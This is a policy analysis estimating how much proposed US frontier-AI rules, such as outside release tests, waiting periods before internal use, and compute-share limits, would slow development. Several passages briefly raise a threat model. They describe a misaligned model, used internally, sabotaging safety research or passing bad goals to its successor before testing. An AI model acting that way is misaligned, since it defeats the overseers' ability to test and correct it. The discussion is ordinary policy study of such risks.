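The draft Great American AI Act would replace the state laws on frontier models with one federal transparency standard. A large developer would do the paperwork once instead of three times, which would save it only about $5.6 million in the first year by Will Rinehart's highest estimate. The change would not noticeably speed up releases, because the state laws hardly delay them now.

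Another light proposal would require developers to publish small research models similar to their large ones. The proposal puts the cost at about 0.2% of the cost of training, or $2 million for a $1 billion run. A small model trains quickly on few chips, so making one need not delay the large one. Secrecy may matter more than money, because rivals could learn some of the large model's methods from a faithful small copy, which would shorten the developer's lead without slowing its work.

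### Outside tests that could block a release

Anthropic at first supported transparency laws, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and that rules written too early might miss them. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay.

Under this plan, a qualified outside tester would check every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei based the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration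 (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, so the two plans would affect delay very differently. It also found that most of the infrastructure OpenAI's plan would need, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing, did not exist yet. Anthropic's plan would need much the same infrastructure, and a release would have to wait if it wasn't ready.

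Amodei's essay sets no time limit for the tests. The figures here assume they take 30 days after the model is otherwise ready, the same length as the voluntary government access period in the June executive order. By the rough estimates in the previous section, development would slow by about 1% if the tests occupied a twentieth of the research team, and by 6% if they delayed the next model by a quarter of those 30 days. A model that failed the tests could be delayed much longer.

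The delay would also depend on what happens when the testers are late. If a developer could launch once a deadline had passed, a backlog would not hold up the release beyond that date, but if it needed a positive answer, every day in the queue would delay the release by a day. A licence of the kind Kevin Hassett compared to drug approval would require a positive answer. Amodei writes in his essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and that AI-designed drugs could jam it. He wants faster approval for those drugs and a new testing regime for AI, but the FAA comparison does not guarantee that the new regime would avoid the same queues.

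In November he expanded the plan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before commercial release. WPXI quotes another principle, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match.

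That last power would be a training gate, which would delay development far more than a release test. Each day that a regulator stops a developer from training its next model delays that model by a day. If generations were 120 days apart, a 30-day block on each would cut the pace by 20%, and the plan doesn't limit how long a block can last.

The case for earlier checks predates these proposals. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could misbehave in internal use, and that thieves could steal its weights. A test just before release would come too late to prevent these harms.

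### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Business Today reports that under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would slow the loop in which AI improves AI and give people time to study each model before it works on the next. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to set the period and a qualified agency to be able to extend it. The wait could therefore exceed 90 days.

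Anthropic's own version of the delay lasts only 14 days. Its CEO, Amodei, defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times).

Three weeks before his essay, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) set out a similar rule in more detail. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or a model works for a long time.

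Wang's rule does not restrict training. A developer could keep training the same model during the wait and file new versions as it went. Wang considered blocking the training of the next version too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing. She also feared an overhang, in which better methods accumulate during the delay and then take effect all at once.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, solely to deal with a specific incident. Amodei's phrase "much more capable" would need a comparison like Wang's before a company could tell which of its models had to wait.

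The formula from the previous section gives an upper limit on the delay. If a new generation arrives every 120 days and each day of waiting delays the next one by a day, waits of 14, 60 and 90 days would cut the pace of development by about 10%, 33% and 43%. A developer would lose that much only if its researchers could do nothing useful until the wait ended. In practice they would keep working with the previous model, so the loss depends on how much the newest one adds to their work.

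Researchers who go back one generation lose about 35% of their output if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain, and about 20% if the gain was twofold.

| Wait per generation | Pace lost if research stops | Pace lost if the older model cuts output by 35% | Pace lost if it cuts output by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| 14 days | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 15% | 9% |
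| 90 days | 43% | 21% | 13% |

The figures in both columns may be out of date. If a new generation doubles output, as Anthropic's October staff poll weakly suggested, a 60-day wait cuts the pace of development by 20% and a 90-day wait cuts it by 27%.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. They found that waiting 60 days per AI model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, by 126 days, and that waiting 14 days per model would delay it by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

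The two methods agree fairly well. If output falls by 35% during the wait, a 60-day wait delays each generation by 21 days and a 14-day wait by about five. The total delay would be 126 days over six generations with the 60-day wait, and about 37 days over seven or eight generations with the 14-day wait. At 120 days per generation, these periods would last between two and two and a half years. Both methods could still be wrong in the same way, since each depends on a guess about how much AI helps AI researchers.

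Gould and Bostock consider the delay too small. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that his proposed wait would not provide that much time. A straight line through their two results gives a delay of about six months for a 90-day wait, still short of the year or two he hoped for.

A loose exemption would shorten the delay further. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety rather than capability research. A law would need someone else to decide, and much research is both. Better tools for finding a model's faults, for example, also help a company make a better model.

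### Research with older models or less computing

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most burdensome proposals that are detailed enough to assess. The group offered them as tentative ideas in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

One idea is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Epoch AI's index has risen about 15 points a year, so a nine-month-old model would be about 11 points behind. If each point adds 9% to researchers' output, as the fourfold estimate implies, researchers would get about 62% less done than with the newest model, or about 38% less on the twofold estimate.

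METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that the lower figure is closer. METR estimates that the company's pace has doubled, and very tentatively credits AI with 80% of the increase. Removing all of that help would therefore cut the pace by about 40%. Models from January 2026 would still provide some of it, so the loss should be somewhat smaller, unless METR's central estimate is too low.

The loss would grow if progress sped up. If the index rose 30 points a year, nine months would cover 22 points, and the higher estimate of lost output would reach 85%. The AI Futures Project counts this in the rule's favour, because the rule would have the most effect where AI is improving fastest and the danger is greatest. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

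The rule would also reverse the usual order of release, with companies selling a model to the public for months before using it in their own research. This would delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage that research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence of whether the models were aligned. The commenter also asked how anyone would decide when training had ended, which matters because developers keep adjusting models after release.

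The group's main alternative is to control computing directly. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to spare regulators from having to tell safety research from capability research, since a company that labeled capability work as safety work would have to reveal it to its competitors.

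By Gan's square-root rule, cutting research from half of a developer's computing to 5% would slow the research by about 68%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would leak enough useful knowledge to equal another 5% of computing, which reduces the slowdown to about 55%. Nobody has measured how research speed varies with computing over a range this wide, so these figures show only that the proposed rule would impose at least as much delay as the nine-month one. If the customers' share rose to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, which the group suggests only as a stopgap.

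It also acknowledges a weakness in both ideas. A fixed share of computing provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least useful. The group's preferred system would have independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates and would cap that risk at something like a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, so the cap would be extremely permissive by aviation standards. It could still stop a company for months if the company's safety work fell short. The cap doesn't specify how long a delay would last, so the delay can't be estimated in advance.

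### Who wants the delay

Supporters of these last proposals intend the delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Amodei wants a much smaller slowdown and rejects a halt. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. All of these supporters would use the figures above to judge how well a rule works, and would see a rule that caused no delay as a failure.

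The same people can regard another kind of delay as harmful. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, an informal post from the summer, recommends against holding back public release unless development and internal use slow down too. It argues that a disaster might begin when a company uses a model internally to build a more capable one. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on before anyone tests the second model for release. Meanwhile the public, governments and outside researchers have older models and don't know how far development has advanced.

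The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, whereas Amodei credits the wait with giving companies time to prepare for AI hacking. They disagree about which danger comes first. The author accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly for biological weapons, which are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, and that a public model lets rivals speed up their own research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing it. On balance the author still favours release, but without much confidence.

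The post lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and liability law among measures that have delayed or could delay public release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act hardly belong on that list, since a developer can publish the required report on launch day. The objection is much stronger against a release licence, and against Amodei's June plan taken alone. It is weaker against his November plan, which would also restrain internal use.

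Other critics want no deliberate slowdown at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. His main complaint was that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off. That is not quite fair to the June essay, which limits the officials' power to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism, though it doesn't explain how that protection would work.

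The AI Futures Project shares some of this worry. It thinks a hostile government could abuse a system based on risk assessments more easily than a rule on computing, which would apply equally to every company. By the same reasoning, a fixed number of days would be harder to abuse than an open-ended test. Amodei's provision for an agency to extend the wait gives up part of that advantage, because the agency could use extensions against a company it disliked.

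### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a deliberate slowdown is that China won't join it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post wrote that slowing down would hand China the keys to the kingdom, and that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is for the West to develop it first.

A waiting period would erode a developer's lead more slowly than a halt. A developer slowed by 15% falls four months behind its old schedule after about 27 months. Chinese developers who kept working at full speed would therefore need about 27 months to close a four-month gap, and twice as long to close an eight-month one. At the 33% ceiling, they would close a four-month gap in a year. Under the nine-month rule, which implies a 40% slowdown, they would close it in ten months.

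These calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. The AI Futures Project thinks it does, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use methods that Americans discovered. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely. Much of its argument depends on that estimate, and the post doesn't show how the group arrived at it. If Chinese companies could do without American models, the time available would be much shorter.

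The group also argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close, though teams would lose some time in restarting. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might let China obtain the most dangerous model soon after an American company trained it. A slowdown that the companies used to improve their security could leave America with a larger lead. Anthropic is acting on a version of this argument, giving security as one reason for delaying its next pretraining run.

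Neither reply makes a long delay possible without China. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing down in the United States alone could gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It warns that an agreement could also leave many chips idle, which might lead to very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. In his November essay, Amodei applauded the incident hotline that Washington had agreed to set up with China, but he also wants to keep the limits on selling China advanced chips.

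### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Le Pogam also complained that rules designed for frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Compulsory outside tests could well keep newcomers out, because a newcomer would pay about as much for a test as a company with a hundred times its revenue. A shortage of testers would make this worse if large customers got the first appointments.

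Waiting periods would instead delay the leading company most if they applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does. A newcomer training its first large model would usually still be behind the leaders, so it could use that model in research at once while they waited. The rule would bind Anthropic whenever it led. Wang's rule compares models within a family and applies only above a minimum level of capability, so its effect on newcomers would depend on where lawmakers set that minimum.

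Requiring developers to use a set share of their computing for customers would hurt newcomers most. A start-up with few customers could not sell 70% of its computing and would have to leave some of it idle, while Anthropic, which has had more demand than it could serve, could easily fill its share. The AI Futures Project's post doesn't address this problem. An exemption below a revenue threshold, like the one in the state laws, would solve most of it.

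Anthropic has a commercial interest in a law that binds everyone. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A mandatory wait for all developers would remove that disadvantage. This is a reason to examine Anthropic's drafting closely, but the rule could still be worth having.

### How soon a rule could bind

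The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader disputed this in the comments, estimating that it would take four to six years to get from introducing a bill to having an enforceable rule. He counted committee work, the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, the creation and funding of an agency, and 12 to 24 months of public consultation. He noted that even after Enron collapsed, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law. Another reader answered that Congress can pass a bill within days in an emergency.

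Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its first duties begin the following January. They can start that soon because the law itself states most of what a company must do. Congress could likewise write a waiting period of a set number of days directly into law. Rules that depend on capability thresholds or licensed testers would take longer, because someone first has to define the thresholds and train the testers.

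The group most wants to slow down AI when it can fully automate programming. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. On the first reader's schedule, a process that began in late 2026 would produce an enforceable rule between 2030 and 2032. By then the rule might delay nothing, because the models it was meant to slow would already exist.

Enforcement would also need outsiders who can see what a company does with its unreleased models. METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and another commenter pointed out that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened to hold up training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry. Without a similar right, a company could break a waiting period unnoticed, and the rule would delay only the companies that followed it.
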